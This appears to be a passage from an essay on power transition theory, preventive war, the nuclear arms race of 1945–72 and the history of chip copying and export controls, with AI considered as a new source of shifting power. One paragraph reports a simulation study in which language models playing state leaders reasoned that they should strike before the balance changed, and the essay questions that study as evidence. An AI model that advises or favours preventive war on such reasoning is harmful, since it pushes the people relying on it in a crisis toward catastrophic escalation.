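A.F.K. Organski, a political scientist, proposed a general theory of these shifts in *World Politics* (1958). Many scholars then believed that an even balance between rivals kept the peace, because neither could be confident of winning. Organski argued that war is most likely when a challenger approaches parity with the leading state, particularly if the challenger is dissatisfied with the rules the leader has made. A weak challenger can't hope to change the rules by force, and a satisfied one has no reason to try. This is close to Gilpin's view that a clear hierarchy is stable, but Organski was more specific about where strength comes from:

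power = population × productivity × political capacity

Productivity here means output per person. Political capacity is a government's ability to draw resources from its population. Scholars often estimate it by comparing the taxes a government collects with the taxes expected from an economy of its kind.

Organski and Jacek Kugler tested the theory on very large wars in *The War Ledger* (1980). According to *War Ledger Data, 1870-1974* (Organski and Kugler 1986), the sample for the outbreak of war includes the Franco-Prussian War, the Russo-Japanese War and the two world wars. They measured power by gross national product, which covers population and productivity but not political capacity, and treated two states as equal if the weaker had at least 80% of the stronger's product. They looked at pairs of states strong enough to contend for leadership, over periods of about twenty years. War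 broke out in five of the ten cases where one state was overtaking another, and in none of the ten cases without overtaking.

On these figures, overtaking was necessary for a major war between contenders but led to one only half the time. But the result depends on only a few wars, and several of the pairs fought in the same world war, so they are not independent cases. It also depends on the measure of power. Henk Houweling and Jan Siccama repeated the study in 1988 with a measure built from five factors and got significantly different results.

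Organski and Kugler also found that the losers of major wars usually returned to their earlier path of growth within about fifteen to twenty years. If so, victory doesn't settle the ranking for long unless the victor also changes how the loser is governed or what it wants.

*An Exploration of AI and Power Transition Theory* (2026) argues that AI may change all three of the theory's inputs to power, whereas scholars tend to treat it as a separate capability or as something that affects particular sectors. The argument is conceptual, with no estimate of the size of any effect.

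Population is the easiest input to quantify. *The Global Demographic Transition and Its Impact on Economic Power* (2026) gives projections in which China's population falls from 1,419 million in 2024 to 639 million in 2100, while the American population grows from 345 million to 421 million. If the two countries had equal political capacity, China would have needed about 24% of American output per person to match American power in 2024, and would need about 66% in 2100. A shrinking population therefore makes parity harder for China to reach, unless AI can do so much of the work that the number of workers hardly matters.

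Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye (2026), in *The Global Transition*, estimate the combined effect of population and AI with a large economic model. In their "transformative" scenario, the share of income going to capital grows ten times faster than it has recently. The United States then produces 25.3% of world output in 2100 and China 16.9%. China's output would be about two thirds of America's, well below Organski and Kugler's 80% mark. But the model's calibration gives the United States a technological edge over China throughout the century, so the result depends on that edge and is not evidence that it will last.

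How output is measured also matters. China's economy is still smaller than the American one at market exchange rates, but it became larger in the mid-2010s when adjusted for China's lower prices. By that second measure, China has already overtaken the United States, so far without a war.

### How often overtaking has led to war

The best-known count is in *Destined for War* (2017), where the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison identified sixteen cases in the past five hundred years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one. Twelve of them ended in war. Allison calls the danger the Thucydides trap, but does not say that war between the United States and China is inevitable.

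The sixteen cases may not all be the same kind of thing. Japan went to war with the United States in 1941 with a far smaller economy and no prospect of overtaking it. Germany's growing influence in Europe after 1990, which Allison counts as one of the peaceful cases, was never a contest for world leadership. The early cases lack reliable economic figures to check who was overtaking whom. With only sixteen cases, the true share ending in war could be anywhere from about 50% to 90%, even if they were a random sample. Allison also has no comparison group, so the count does not show whether wars were less common between great powers whose ranks were not changing.

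A review essay published by ISSF (2018), a forum for scholars of international security, calls Allison's argument overdrawn and dangerous. The danger is presumably that governments that expect war will prepare for it in ways that make it more likely. That would be a reason to present the argument carefully, but not evidence that it is wrong.

Lebow and Valentino (2009), in *Lost in transition*, challenge the theory more directly, finding little support for any of its main empirical implications. Power transitions were very rare, seldom came from different rates of economic growth and mostly happened peacefully. Transitions resulted from wars more often than they caused them. When rising and dominant powers did fight, neither side was mainly trying to revise or defend the international order. Lebow and Valentino also doubt that there was usually an order for a rising power to take over, since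 almost no state has been able to arrange the system for long to suit itself at the expense of the other major powers.

If Germany lost its rank because it lost two world wars, then counting those wars as the result of a change in rank gets the order of events partly wrong. An expected change in rank may still have caused the fighting, and the wars may then have produced a different change. To find out, one would have to know what the leaders believed at the time, which a count of cases can't show.

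Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent studied declining great powers in the Belfer Center's *Resurrecting Retrenchment* (2011). They counted a decline whenever a great power fell at least one place in the ranking by share of economic production and stayed there for five years or more. They found eighteen such declines since 1870. War broke out around the time of the change in rank in one to four of them (6–22%). In eleven to fifteen, the declining state retrenched, meaning it reduced its commitments to fit its resources.

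The average declining state cut its military personnel by 0.8% over five years, while other great powers increased theirs by 2.1%. Its military budget grew by 2.2%, compared with 8.4% for other great powers. Declining states were 26% less likely than the average great power to start a dispute, and those in steep decline signed about twice as many alliance agreements. Britain's withdrawal from American waters and its alliance with Japan fit this pattern. Six of the fifteen states that retrenched eventually regained their rank, while none of the declining states that didn't retrench did. Retrenchment may not have caused these recoveries, because states with better prospects may have found it easier to retrench.

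MacDonald and Parent later extended the work in a book covering sixteen cases, according to Defense One (2018), and again found that most states responded sensibly to relative decline.

MacDonald and Parent's figure of 6–22% and Allison's 75% differ mostly because they count different things. Allison looks for a rising state that threatens the leader, and may be more likely to notice one if a war followed. MacDonald and Parent include any drop in rank, even from third to fourth, which may not frighten anybody. Neither percentage is a good estimate of the chance of war between the United States and China. It is more useful to know that states have often fallen in rank without fighting, because we can then ask what was different when they did fight.

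### Why a rising state cannot promise restraint

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, begins from the fact that wars cost lives and money. If both sides know roughly how a war would end, they could agree to that outcome beforehand and avoid those losses. A good explanation of a war therefore has to show what prevented such a deal. A state's expectation of gain isn't enough to explain the war, because the state would have gained more from the same result without fighting.

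One obstacle is private information. A government knows things about its forces and its resolve that its rival doesn't, and it has a reason to exaggerate both, so its statements are poor evidence. A rising state may even fight to prove that it is stronger than others realise, as Hawtrey feared.

The other main obstacle is the commitment problem. A rising state wants to avoid an attack while it is still weak, so it has good reason to promise restraint. But no court or police force can hold it to that promise. Once it is stronger, it can demand more, and the declining state must then accept worse terms or fight from a worse position. Knowing this, the declining state may start a preventive war, which is a war begun now to avoid facing a stronger rival later.

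This can happen even when both sides understand each other and agree exactly about who is stronger now and who will be stronger later. In Fearon's account, the declining state fears the peace terms it will later have to accept, even if it doesn't expect an invasion.

Fearon's example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders worried about the growth of Russian military power. Even without attacking, a stronger Russia could have pursued a more aggressive policy in the Balkans, which threatened to break up Austria-Hungary, Germany's main ally. Russia might have liked to promise restraint there to avoid a war, but Fearon argues that such a promise would have been so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth making.

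Germany was rising relative to Britain, but its leaders thought it was about to decline relative to Russia. The fear that made them willing to risk war in 1914 was mainly about armies and railways in the east. A theory limited to the leading state and its challenger would leave out that fear.

### A worked example

Suppose two states dispute something worth 1 in each period, such as control of a region. The declining state would win a war now with probability *p*, and later with a lower probability *p′*. The winner takes everything from then on. War lowers the declining state's payoff by *c* in each period, and *W* is the total weight that state gives to the future compared with the present.

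If it fights now, it can expect *p* − *c* in every period, so war is worth (*p* − *c*)(1 + *W*).

In peace, the most its rival can give it today is the whole prize, worth 1. Later the rival will give it only what it could then get by fighting, which is *p′* − *c*, or nothing if that is negative. The best possible peace is therefore worth 1 + *W* × max(0, *p′* − *c*).

Let *p* be 0.7 and *W* be 5:

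| Later chance of winning (*p′*) | Cost of war (*c*) | War now | Best peace | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 2.0 | War |
| 0.65 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 3.25 | Peace |
| 0.4 | 1 | −1.8 | 1.0 | Peace |

A declining state whose chance of winning a war is about to drop from 0.7 to 0.4 prefers to fight now, even if its rival offers it everything today. If its chance will drop only to 0.65, it prefers a peaceful bargain. When the cost of war, *c*, is 0.2, the threshold between war and peace is a drop of 0.10.

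The speed of the decline matters as well as its size. If the same fall from 0.7 to 0.4 took six periods, with a drop of 0.05 in each, the declining state would never prefer war. In each period, its rival could offer enough to make up for the slightly worse terms in the next one. When the whole drop comes at once, even everything the rival can offer in the period before it is too little.

Very high costs remove the incentive. With *c* at 1, war destroys as much as the prize is worth, so the declining state is better off with peace however weak it will be later. In the case where *p′* is 0.4, the incentive disappears once *c* rises above about 0.53.

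The example depends on how much the state cares about the future. With *W* at 50 instead of 5, a drop of just over 0.01 would be enough for war, because the example assumes that the rival keeps all the savings from peace once it is stronger. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) drops this assumption. In that version, the rising state offers everything it can credibly promise and keeps only what it could win by fighting. War still follows if power shifts in a single period by more than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains of the prize after each side has received what it could get by fighting.

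For states that care a great deal about the future, Powell's condition for war simplifies to Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*, where *d* is the fraction of the prize that war destroys and Δ is the coming increase in the rising state's chance of winning. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, the shift must exceed 0.25. If it destroys half or more, no shift is large enough, since a probability can't rise by more than 1. Powell's version therefore gives firmer support to the conclusion that large, fast shifts are the dangerous ones, and that even these don't lead to war when war would be very destructive.

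Powell shows that the same condition covers two other situations. One is an advantage from striking first, because a state that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike. The other is a dispute over something that is itself a source of strength. For example, ceding part of Czechoslovakia to Germany in 1938 also made Germany stronger in the next dispute. The same could be true of a dispute over a region that makes most of the world's advanced chips.

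A rising state can sometimes solve the problem by giving away part of its new strength. Under the old European custom of "compensation", a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too, and Fearon interprets the custom in this way. But territory is easier to divide than industrial growth or technical knowledge.

### How well the model fits the wars

The model helps to explain why Britain never fought a preventive war against its industrial rivals, Germany and the United States. Fisher suggested to King Edward VII that the navy destroy the German fleet in harbour, but the king thought the idea mad. German industry had caught up only gradually, and Britain could keep its naval lead by building more ships. The United States grew faster, but a war would have put Canada at risk, and the concessions that Americans could later demand concerned places that mattered less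 to Britain.

MacDonald and Parent found that the faster a state declined, the more it retrenched and the less it got into disputes, whereas Fearon and Powell predict that fast declines are the most likely to cause preventive wars. Both may be right, because even a fast change in economic rank usually takes years and may alter the chance of winning a war by only a few percentage points in the time it takes to renegotiate a bargain. Most of the eighteen declines were probably below the threshold for preventive war. If so, peaceful retrenchment in the past is reassuring about gradual economic decline but not about a sudden shift.

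Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue that most sudden shifts in power come from deliberate military investments, such as a nuclear weapons programme, and not from economic growth. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, introduces their work to general readers. If a rival can see the investment, the threat of a preventive war may be enough to stop it. If the rival can't see it, a government may be tempted to finish the work in secret, and the rival may attack on ambiguous evidence. Their main example is the 2003 American invasion of Iraq, which turned out to have no active nuclear weapons programme. On this view, secrecy is a separate danger because it can lead to a war over a shift in power that isn't happening.

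Some rising states have started wars, which is harder for the model to explain because a rising state should gain by waiting. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, cite Germany and Japan in the Second World War as examples. They argue that earlier theories wrongly treated economic growth as independent of relations between states. Japan depended on imported oil, which the United States, Britain and the Netherlands cut off in 1941. Japanese leaders could then expect their forces to weaken month by month, so the embargo helped give a rising state the motives of a declining one.

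Simulations offer weaker evidence. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), language models played the leaders of rival states in nuclear crises. In every game about a power transition, the models reasoned that an opportunity was closing and that they should act before the balance changed. The paper treats this as strong support for the theory. But the rising side was told in the scenario that the opportunity might not come again, and the models had presumably been trained on the books that set out the theory. The result may be useful to anyone thinking of taking advice from such a model in a crisis, but it is much weaker evidence of what human governments would do.

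*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's model to the period before one state develops AI far beyond human ability. It argues that the risk of war in that period is significant, mainly because of commitment problems. Whether that is right depends on how suddenly AI could change the outcome of a war and whether rivals could foresee the change.

Whether a change of rank leads to war also depends on how destructive leaders expect the war to be. He and colleagues contrast today's great powers with those of 1914, many of whose leaders expected a short war and believed that attacking was easier than defending. Almost no one would have had a reason to start that war if they had foreseen how destructive it would be. Nuclear weapons later made the destruction much harder to underestimate, but for the first four years only the United States had them, and some Americans argued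 for attacking the Soviet Union before it could build its own.

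## Nuclear weapons, 1945 to 1972: from one state's monopoly to mutual deterrence

### What the monopoly was worth

The United States had two atomic bombs in 1945, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949, according to figures declassified by the U.S. Department of Energy (1993). Few were ready to use. In April 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had just taken charge of the bombs, told President Harry Truman that none was fully assembled. At the end of 1948 the air force had only about thirty bombers modified to carry them.

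American planners did not expect such a force to win a war by itself. In May 1949 a military committee estimated that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would destroy 30–40% of Soviet industry, but might also unite the Soviet people and make them more willing to fight (Gentile 2000, *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*). Soviet armies could meanwhile overrun most of Western Europe, and the war plan that the Joint Chiefs of Staff approved that December assumed they would. Allied forces would hold Britain and North Africa and then fight their way back onto the continent, much as they had in 1942–45 (Holloway, *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*). Soviet planners seem to have pictured the war in the same way.

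The monopoly also ended sooner than Americans expected. Stalin ordered a crash programme two weeks after Hiroshima, and Soviet spies inside the American project had already supplied much of the information it needed. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb on 29 August 1949, twenty months after its own deadline but several years earlier than the CIA thought probable.

The bomb had mixed effects on diplomacy. Holloway thinks it gave American leaders the confidence to commit to defending Western Europe in the North Atlantic Treaty of 1949. But it also made Stalin more stubborn, because he feared that any concession would look like weakness and invite more pressure. Truman never openly threatened to use the bomb against the Soviet Union, and the B-29 bombers he sent to Europe during the Berlin crisis of 1948 could not carry it.

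### Why the Baruch Plan failed

In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority take control of uranium mining and every dangerous atomic plant. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls worked. The Soviet Union wanted the weapons banned first and inspections later. Either order created a commitment problem, because one side had to trust the other with a temporary advantage, and the talks deadlocked.

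The National Security Council's *NSC 68*, a secret American policy paper of April 1950, described several obstacles to international control of atomic weapons. Inspectors would need free access to the whole of the Soviet Union, which the Soviet system could not tolerate. Moscow would also regard any authority it did not dominate as an American one. Even perfect controls could only give warning of a violation, since everyone would still know how to build a bomb. The more bomb material the Soviet Union made, the more it could hide, so an agreement would offer less security the longer the two sides delayed it.

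*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports a blunter explanation from Boudreaux and colleagues, that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. This is compatible with the American account, since even a sincere plan could have left the Soviet Union permanently behind in experience.

### The case for preventive war

In December 1947 a board that had evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini recommended redefining aggression so that the United States could strike first at a state preparing an atomic attack. The Joint Chiefs thought President Truman should consider the idea. They bracketed the relevant paragraphs for him and left the decision to him.

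The public advocates of preventive war came later, about a year after the Soviet test. While the American monopoly lasted, most officials had expected it to continue for several more years. General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, recommended a preventive war in an interview in 1950, and the head of the air force removed him from his post. In August of that year the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said the United States should accept "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". The State Department disowned the speech.

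Truman wrote in his memoirs, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." Gentile warns that Truman was partly projecting later ideas about deterrence onto a period when planners were thinking about how to win. Documents of the time give other reasons against preventive war. *NSC 68* listed war among four possible courses and recommended a military build-up instead. It doubted that an atomic attack would keep Soviet forces out of Western Europe, and held that the country could fight only in response to aggression so clear that the overwhelming majority of Americans would support going to war.

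Dwight Eisenhower, who became president in 1953, was less sure in private than in public that the United States should reject preventive war. In a memorandum that September, he wondered whether duty to future generations might one day require the country to start a war at the best available moment. In 1954 he told reporters that there were moral, political and other reasons against preventive war, and by the end of the year official policy ruled it out.

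It is hard to say which reason mattered most. *Rethinking the Bomb* (2019) argues that neither theorists nor historians have fully explained important American choices about nuclear weapons. The moral objection was real, but American leaders never had to weigh it against a military plan that promised a quick victory. In 1949 the United States had too few bombs to be confident of winning. By 1952 it had 841, but the Soviet Union had about 50 and could probably have hit American allies. American restraint is therefore weak evidence of what a government would do if it believed its lead was both decisive and about to disappear.

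### Hydrogen bombs, Berlin and Cuba

After the Soviet test, Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb. The United States tested its first in November 1952, with a yield of 10 megatons, and a test in 1954 was more than 1,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The Soviet Union tested an intermediate design in August 1953 and a true hydrogen bomb in November 1955, so the second American monopoly lasted only three years.

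Stockpiles also grew. The American numbers below come from the 1993 release and the U.S. Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024). The Soviet numbers are outside estimates, such as those in CNDP's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, and are less certain.

| Warheads | United States | Soviet Union | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 170 | 1 | 170 |
| 1950 | 299 | 5 | 60 |
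| 1952 | 841 | 50 | 17 |
| 1962 | 25,540 | 3,322 | 7.7 |
| 1965 | 31,139 | 6,129 | 5.1 |
| 1970 | 26,008 | 11,643 | 2.2 |

By the mid-1950s political leaders on both sides understood that a nuclear war would be a catastrophe. Holloway stresses that this was common knowledge: each leader knew that the others understood it, and knew that they knew he did. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, concluded that the side with the stronger nerves would win a crisis. In November 1958 he gave the Western powers six months to accept a new status for West Berlin. Soviet forces around the city were far stronger, but Eisenhower refused to promise that a war there would stay non-nuclear, and Khrushchev let the deadline pass. He tried again with John F. Kennedy in 1961 and settled for building the Berlin Wall.

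In May 1962 Khrushchev decided to station nuclear missiles in Cuba, largely to improve the Soviet position against the United States. American officials discovered the sites on 15 October, and a week later Kennedy announced a naval blockade. On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles. In return Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly promised to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

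These outcomes do not clearly show how much nuclear superiority mattered. The Soviet Union had the weaker nuclear arsenal in both crises, but it was also trying to change the existing arrangement, which may be harder than defending it. The United States also had a large conventional advantage around Cuba.

### How second-strike capability reduced the danger

Nuclear forces in the 1950s were vulnerable because many bombers stood on a small number of airfields, where a surprise attack might have destroyed most of them. Each side therefore had a reason to strike first if war seemed close. *NSC 68* had warned that two large arsenals in that position might act "not as a deterrent, but as an incitement to war".

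Second-strike capability, meaning forces that can survive an attack and still retaliate, removes much of this pressure. If a state can't destroy its rival's forces, it gains little by attacking first. Its rival then has less reason to fear a surprise attack, and so less reason to launch early on an ambiguous warning, which lets both sides wait in a crisis. Underground silos and missile submarines made this capability possible. NRDC's *Table of US Nuclear Warheads* shows American warheads on submarine missiles rising from 34 in 1960 to 605 in 1964.

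The weaker state doesn't need equal numbers. Holloway puts the Soviet force in 1962 at 36 intercontinental missiles. Suppose an American attack had a 95% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance that at least one survived would be

1 − 0.95³⁶ ≈ 84%.

One surviving missile could kill hundreds of thousands of people or more. The real odds depended on things this calculation leaves out, such as Soviet submarines and bombers, or a successful attack on the commanders who would order retaliation. But the calculation explains why Kennedy had so little confidence in a safe attack, even with almost eight times as many warheads as the Soviet Union.

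Leaders had accepted that nuclear war would be a catastrophe before either side had a secure second strike, but they took much longer to accept that they could not escape this danger. In 1961 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs was still telling Kennedy that the American war plan should allow the United States to "prevail". The Soviet chief of staff expected to win too. Secrecy and Soviet bragging made the balance hard to judge, and many Americans believed the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles until satellite photographs showed otherwise in the summer of 1961.

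*In Search of Superiority* (Njolstad, 1994) dates the American strategy of "assured destruction", which relied on the ability to retaliate, to 1964–73. It describes all of Cold War policy as a continuous search for superiority. *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (Norris, 2013) attributes the growth of the American arsenal partly to competition between the armed services, which each wanted nuclear missions. Officials could also justify almost any number of weapons in the name of deterrence. According to *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* (Kristensen and Norris, 2013), the world total kept rising until 1986, when it exceeded 70,000.

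### The agreements of 1963 to 1972

During the Cuban crisis, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up the hotline, a direct teleprinter link. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let the five states that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them, while other members agreed not to acquire them in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament talks. France and China, two of the five, joined only in 1992.

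The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in 1969 and produced two agreements in May 1972. One froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years, at about 2,360 Soviet and 1,710 American. It did not limit warheads, so both sides kept fitting more of them to each missile. The other, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, limited each country to two defended sites with 100 interceptors each. A good enough defence would have threatened the other side's ability to retaliate, and that side would then have built more missiles or become readier to fire them early.

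In 1950 the National Security Council expected that effective international control would require a major change in relative power, by which it meant a stronger West. The limited agreements of 1968–72 did follow a major change, but the Soviet Union was the side that had grown stronger. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues think the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable and shared an interest in keeping other states from acquiring nuclear weapons. The order of events fits this view, though it is only one case. Mutual deterrence came first, and negotiated rules then made it somewhat cheaper and safer.

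### Skill or luck

Two incidents suggest that the peace of these years was less secure than it looks. On 5 October 1960 a new American radar in Greenland detected the rising moon and reported a massive missile attack. Officers doubted the warning partly because Khrushchev was in New York. On 27 October 1962 American ships dropped practice depth charges near a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By one officer's account, the captain ordered the crew to ready the torpedo, but others, including Vasily Arkhipov, calmed him down. Other Soviet submariners have disputed this account.

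Norris also points to the risk of accidents. American bombers carrying hydrogen bombs were constantly in the air for years, until crashes in Spain and Greenland led the air force to stop the practice in 1968. He also thinks it was lucky that the Cuban crisis came when only the United States had mature nuclear forces, because two forces on high alert would have been more dangerous. The theory of second-strike capability suggests almost the opposite, since the weaker side in 1962 had the most reason to fear losing its weapons. Which effect is larger depends on whether the later forces were ready to fire at once or could safely wait, and many fit both descriptions.

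The absence of nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union is poor evidence that they were safe from it. If the chance of nuclear war had been 3% in every year from 1949 to 1972, they would still have had about a 50% chance of avoiding it, and at 1% a year, a 79% chance. But leaders reduced the danger after 1962 through better communication, safer practices and fewer direct challenges. *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of the American official Paul Nitze, counts Berlin in 1961 and Cuba in 1962 as the only two genuine nuclear crises of the Cold War. The later stability therefore seems to have come mostly from leaders' efforts, while luck probably mattered more in avoiding war before then.

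Mutual deterrence may not be permanent. In 2017 the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that more accurate missiles and better sensors were making it easier to find and destroy an enemy's nuclear forces. If a state has 36 missiles, raising an attacker's chance of destroying each one from 95% to 99% cuts the chance that any survive from 84% to 30%. With 200 missiles, the chance that any survive a 99% effective attack would still be 87%, so small arsenals are most at risk. Some analysts expect AI to increase this risk by helping to find submarines or stop missiles.

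### The limits of the comparison with AI

Each warhead was so destructive that a state with a tenth as many as its rival could still deter an attack, but having a tenth of a rival's computing capacity offers no similar guarantee. A bomb also works without any change to the wider economy, while much of AI's effect on national power would come through its use in ordinary industries.

A new nuclear power was hard to miss. American aircraft picked up fallout within days of the Soviet test in 1949, and Truman announced it the following month. No single event would reveal a rival's progress in AI so clearly. Hatz's review of 43 works comparing AI with nuclear weapons also finds that governments lack a shared sense of danger about AI like the one Hiroshima created about nuclear weapons.

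Verification would be harder too. Satellites could count missile silos and submarines, and limiting them did not restrict the civilian economy. In their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical. To tell them apart, inspectors would have to look into a rival's military and commercial secrets. Several works that Hatz reviews therefore propose monitoring AI chips, somewhat as inspectors monitor uranium. Chips are physical objects that only a few companies can make, whereas a trained model is a file that a thief could copy without limit. But chips give off no radiation to help inspectors find them.

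## Who makes the chips: the Soviet Union, Japan and Taiwan from 1957 to now

### How the Soviet Union copied American chips

In 1957 eight engineers founded Fairchild Semiconductor in California. By 1959 engineers there and at Texas Instruments had invented the integrated circuit, which puts many transistors on one piece of silicon. The Soviet Union had good physicists, and in the early 1960s it began building Zelenograd, a city near Moscow for microelectronics research. Around then a Soviet student, Boris Malin, came home from a year in Pennsylvania with an SN-51, one of the first integrated circuits sold in the United States. Alexander Shokin, the official who ran Soviet microelectronics, looked at it under a microscope and told his engineers to copy it. CPU Shack's *Soviet’s First Planar Integrated Circuits* (2025) quotes the story from Chris Miller's history of the industry, *Chip War*.

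Soviet policy in the 1980s was still to copy foreign chips. When engineers at Zelenograd wanted to develop their own design, their superiors told them to drop it and copy a Texas chip that the United States used in aircraft radars (Asia Times, 2022).

Export controls, which are government limits on providing technology abroad, kept the Soviet Union from freely buying what it needed. The United States and its allies coordinated these controls through CoCom, a committee whose members were Japan and most of NATO. Leese (2023), in *The Cold War Computer Arms Race*, puts the number of restricted items at more than 500. When relations improved in the 1970s, Western governments allowed more computer sales if Western inspectors could live in the Soviet Union, check how buyers used the machines and reduce the machines' power if necessary. Soviet planners had ordered a 260% increase in computer production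 in 1970, which their industry could not deliver. Leese argues that they therefore came to rely on Western machines and gave up most independent development. They stole more technology when they doubted that the West would keep selling it.

In 1985 Robert Gates, then in charge of analysis at the CIA, sent out an American government paper on the thefts (*Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates*). The paper describes two Soviet programmes. One obtained single items for engineers to copy, with a budget of about half a billion roubles a year. The other acquired production machinery in bulk, including more than 2,500 major pieces of Western chip-making equipment in about ten years. Much of this went through private dealers. One dealer, the West German Richard Mueller, reportedly had more than 75 companies at one point, according to *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem*, a chapter in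 a 1987 National Academies study of export controls.

Most Soviet integrated circuits were based on Western originals. The Soviet version of Intel's 8080A processor even copied its part number. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) estimated that a team needed one to four years to work out how a microprocessor was built and make its own version. Engineers usually had to adapt the design to what Soviet factories could produce. Software was much easier to steal because even a novice could duplicate a program from a single copy.

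### Why copying kept it years behind

By the CIA's timeline, Soviet copies of American microprocessors appeared four to seven years after the originals. This was a serious handicap because chips were improving quickly. By the dates in Irwin's *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* (1996), the capacity of the leading memory chip quadrupled about every three years from 1970 to 1985. At that rate, a country five years behind has memory chips with about a tenth of the leader's capacity (4^(5/3) ≈ 10).

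Working out a design was also easier than manufacturing it. The National Academies panel noted that American firms needed great care and a lot of time to duplicate a product in their own foreign factories, even with all the details of the process. In the 1970s the Soviet Union bought a complete factory from Japan to make plated-wire memory, an older technology that resisted radiation. The Japanese seller handed over the factory in December 1976, the year it stopped making such memory itself. In its first 18 months the Soviet plant made fewer than 8 million bits, under 5% of its rated capacity. According to an account in the CIA report, the cause was the poor quality of Soviet metals.

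Low output made the problem worse. Companies outside the communist countries shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet output was between a hundredth and a thousandth of that. American manufacturers said that large volumes had helped them find out which steps ruined chips, and Soviet factories had fewer chances to learn this.

The CIA also blamed production quotas that discouraged managers from trying anything new, and secrecy that kept Soviet engineers from learning what others had already done. *Selling the Russians the Rope?* similarly found that, in the fields where it lagged, the Soviet Union had a poor record of learning from imported technology, for reasons deeply rooted in its political and economic structure.

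Copying may have helped keep the Soviet Union behind. The National Academies panel thought that depending on outdated Western equipment might have maintained or even widened the Soviet lag, particularly in computing. It put the lag at about five to ten years for most technologies with both civilian and military uses, and saw no sign of it closing. In the paper that Gates sent out, by contrast, the Western lead in microelectronics falls from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years. The CIA also estimated a lead of four to six years for microprocessors in 1985, but expected it to grow. The paper's more optimistic account of Soviet progress should be treated with some caution, because it was a public document meant to win support for tighter controls.

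These findings can fit together. Stolen designs and machines probably helped the Soviet Union in the 1970s, when a chip was still simple enough to trace. By the mid-1980s, anyone copying a chip had to trace hundreds of thousands of connections and also master the processing steps. Even the Gates paper predicted that the gap would widen as chips became more complex.

It's harder to say how much CoCom contributed. About 70% of the acquisitions that Soviet officials considered most significant were probably subject to some Western control, so the controls often failed. But the Soviet programme for single items met only about a third of its requests each year. The National Academies panel judged espionage the most valuable channel, and export controls do little to stop spies. From this evidence, I think the controls probably slowed a country that already had trouble using the technology it acquired.

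### What the lag did to Soviet military power

The Soviet Union could still equip its most important weapons, because it needed few computers for them and could design around the computers' faults. Soviet long-range missiles, for example, carried three computers in case one failed, whereas the American Minuteman used one. The CIA thought the lag had done more damage to systems that had to process large amounts of data quickly, such as missile defences and command networks. It admitted that it rarely had evidence that computers had delayed a particular weapon.

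Soviet conventional forces were more exposed. In the late 1970s the United States began demonstrating Assault Breaker, a set of radars, computers and guided missiles for destroying tanks far behind the front. Soviet plans for a war in Europe depended on sending forward successive waves of armoured units. According to Leese, the Soviet military simulated Assault Breaker in a war game in 1979 and found that those plans would fail if the system worked as claimed. In 1983 the chief of the Soviet general staff, Nikolai Ogarkov, told the American journalist Leslie Gelb, "We will never be able to catch up with you in modern arms" without an economic revolution. He doubted that an economic revolution was possible without a political one.

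That was a general's private complaint, and generals often want more money. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Closing Arms Technology Gap, U.S. Says* reported that in 1988 the Pentagon still thought Soviet tanks and artillery matched or led the West's. The Soviet Union also kept its second-strike capability, so the lag in chips did not expose it to attack. The lag did make its large conventional army less useful, at a time when the government was already spending 10–15% of national output on the military. Leese, a US Navy captain who wants to apply the lesson to China, credits American pressure with much of the outcome. But the Soviet collapse in 1991 had other causes too, including low oil prices and the republics' demands for independence, so we cannot tell from it what a lag in chips does by itself.

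### Japan's lead in memory chips

Japan had the production skills that the Soviet Union lacked. Its companies concentrated on dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the working memory of a computer. One firm's DRAM chip could replace another's, so buyers cared mostly about price and reliability. Japanese firms were good at making chips in large numbers with few defects, and by 1982 they dominated the DRAM market.

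| Share of world sales, % | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| DRAM, 1978 | 70 | under 30 |
| DRAM, 1986 | 20 | 75 |
| All chips, 1978 | 55 | 28 |
| All chips, 1987 | 44 | 50 |
| All chips, 1989 | 35 | 51 |

The figures up to 1987 come from *1986 U.S.–Japan Semiconductor Agreement* on Kris Yotam's wiki, which credits the DRAM shares to Irwin. The Heritage Foundation gives the shares for 1989, citing an American advisory committee. The sources may count sales slightly differently, which could explain part of the fall in the American share between 1987 and 1989.

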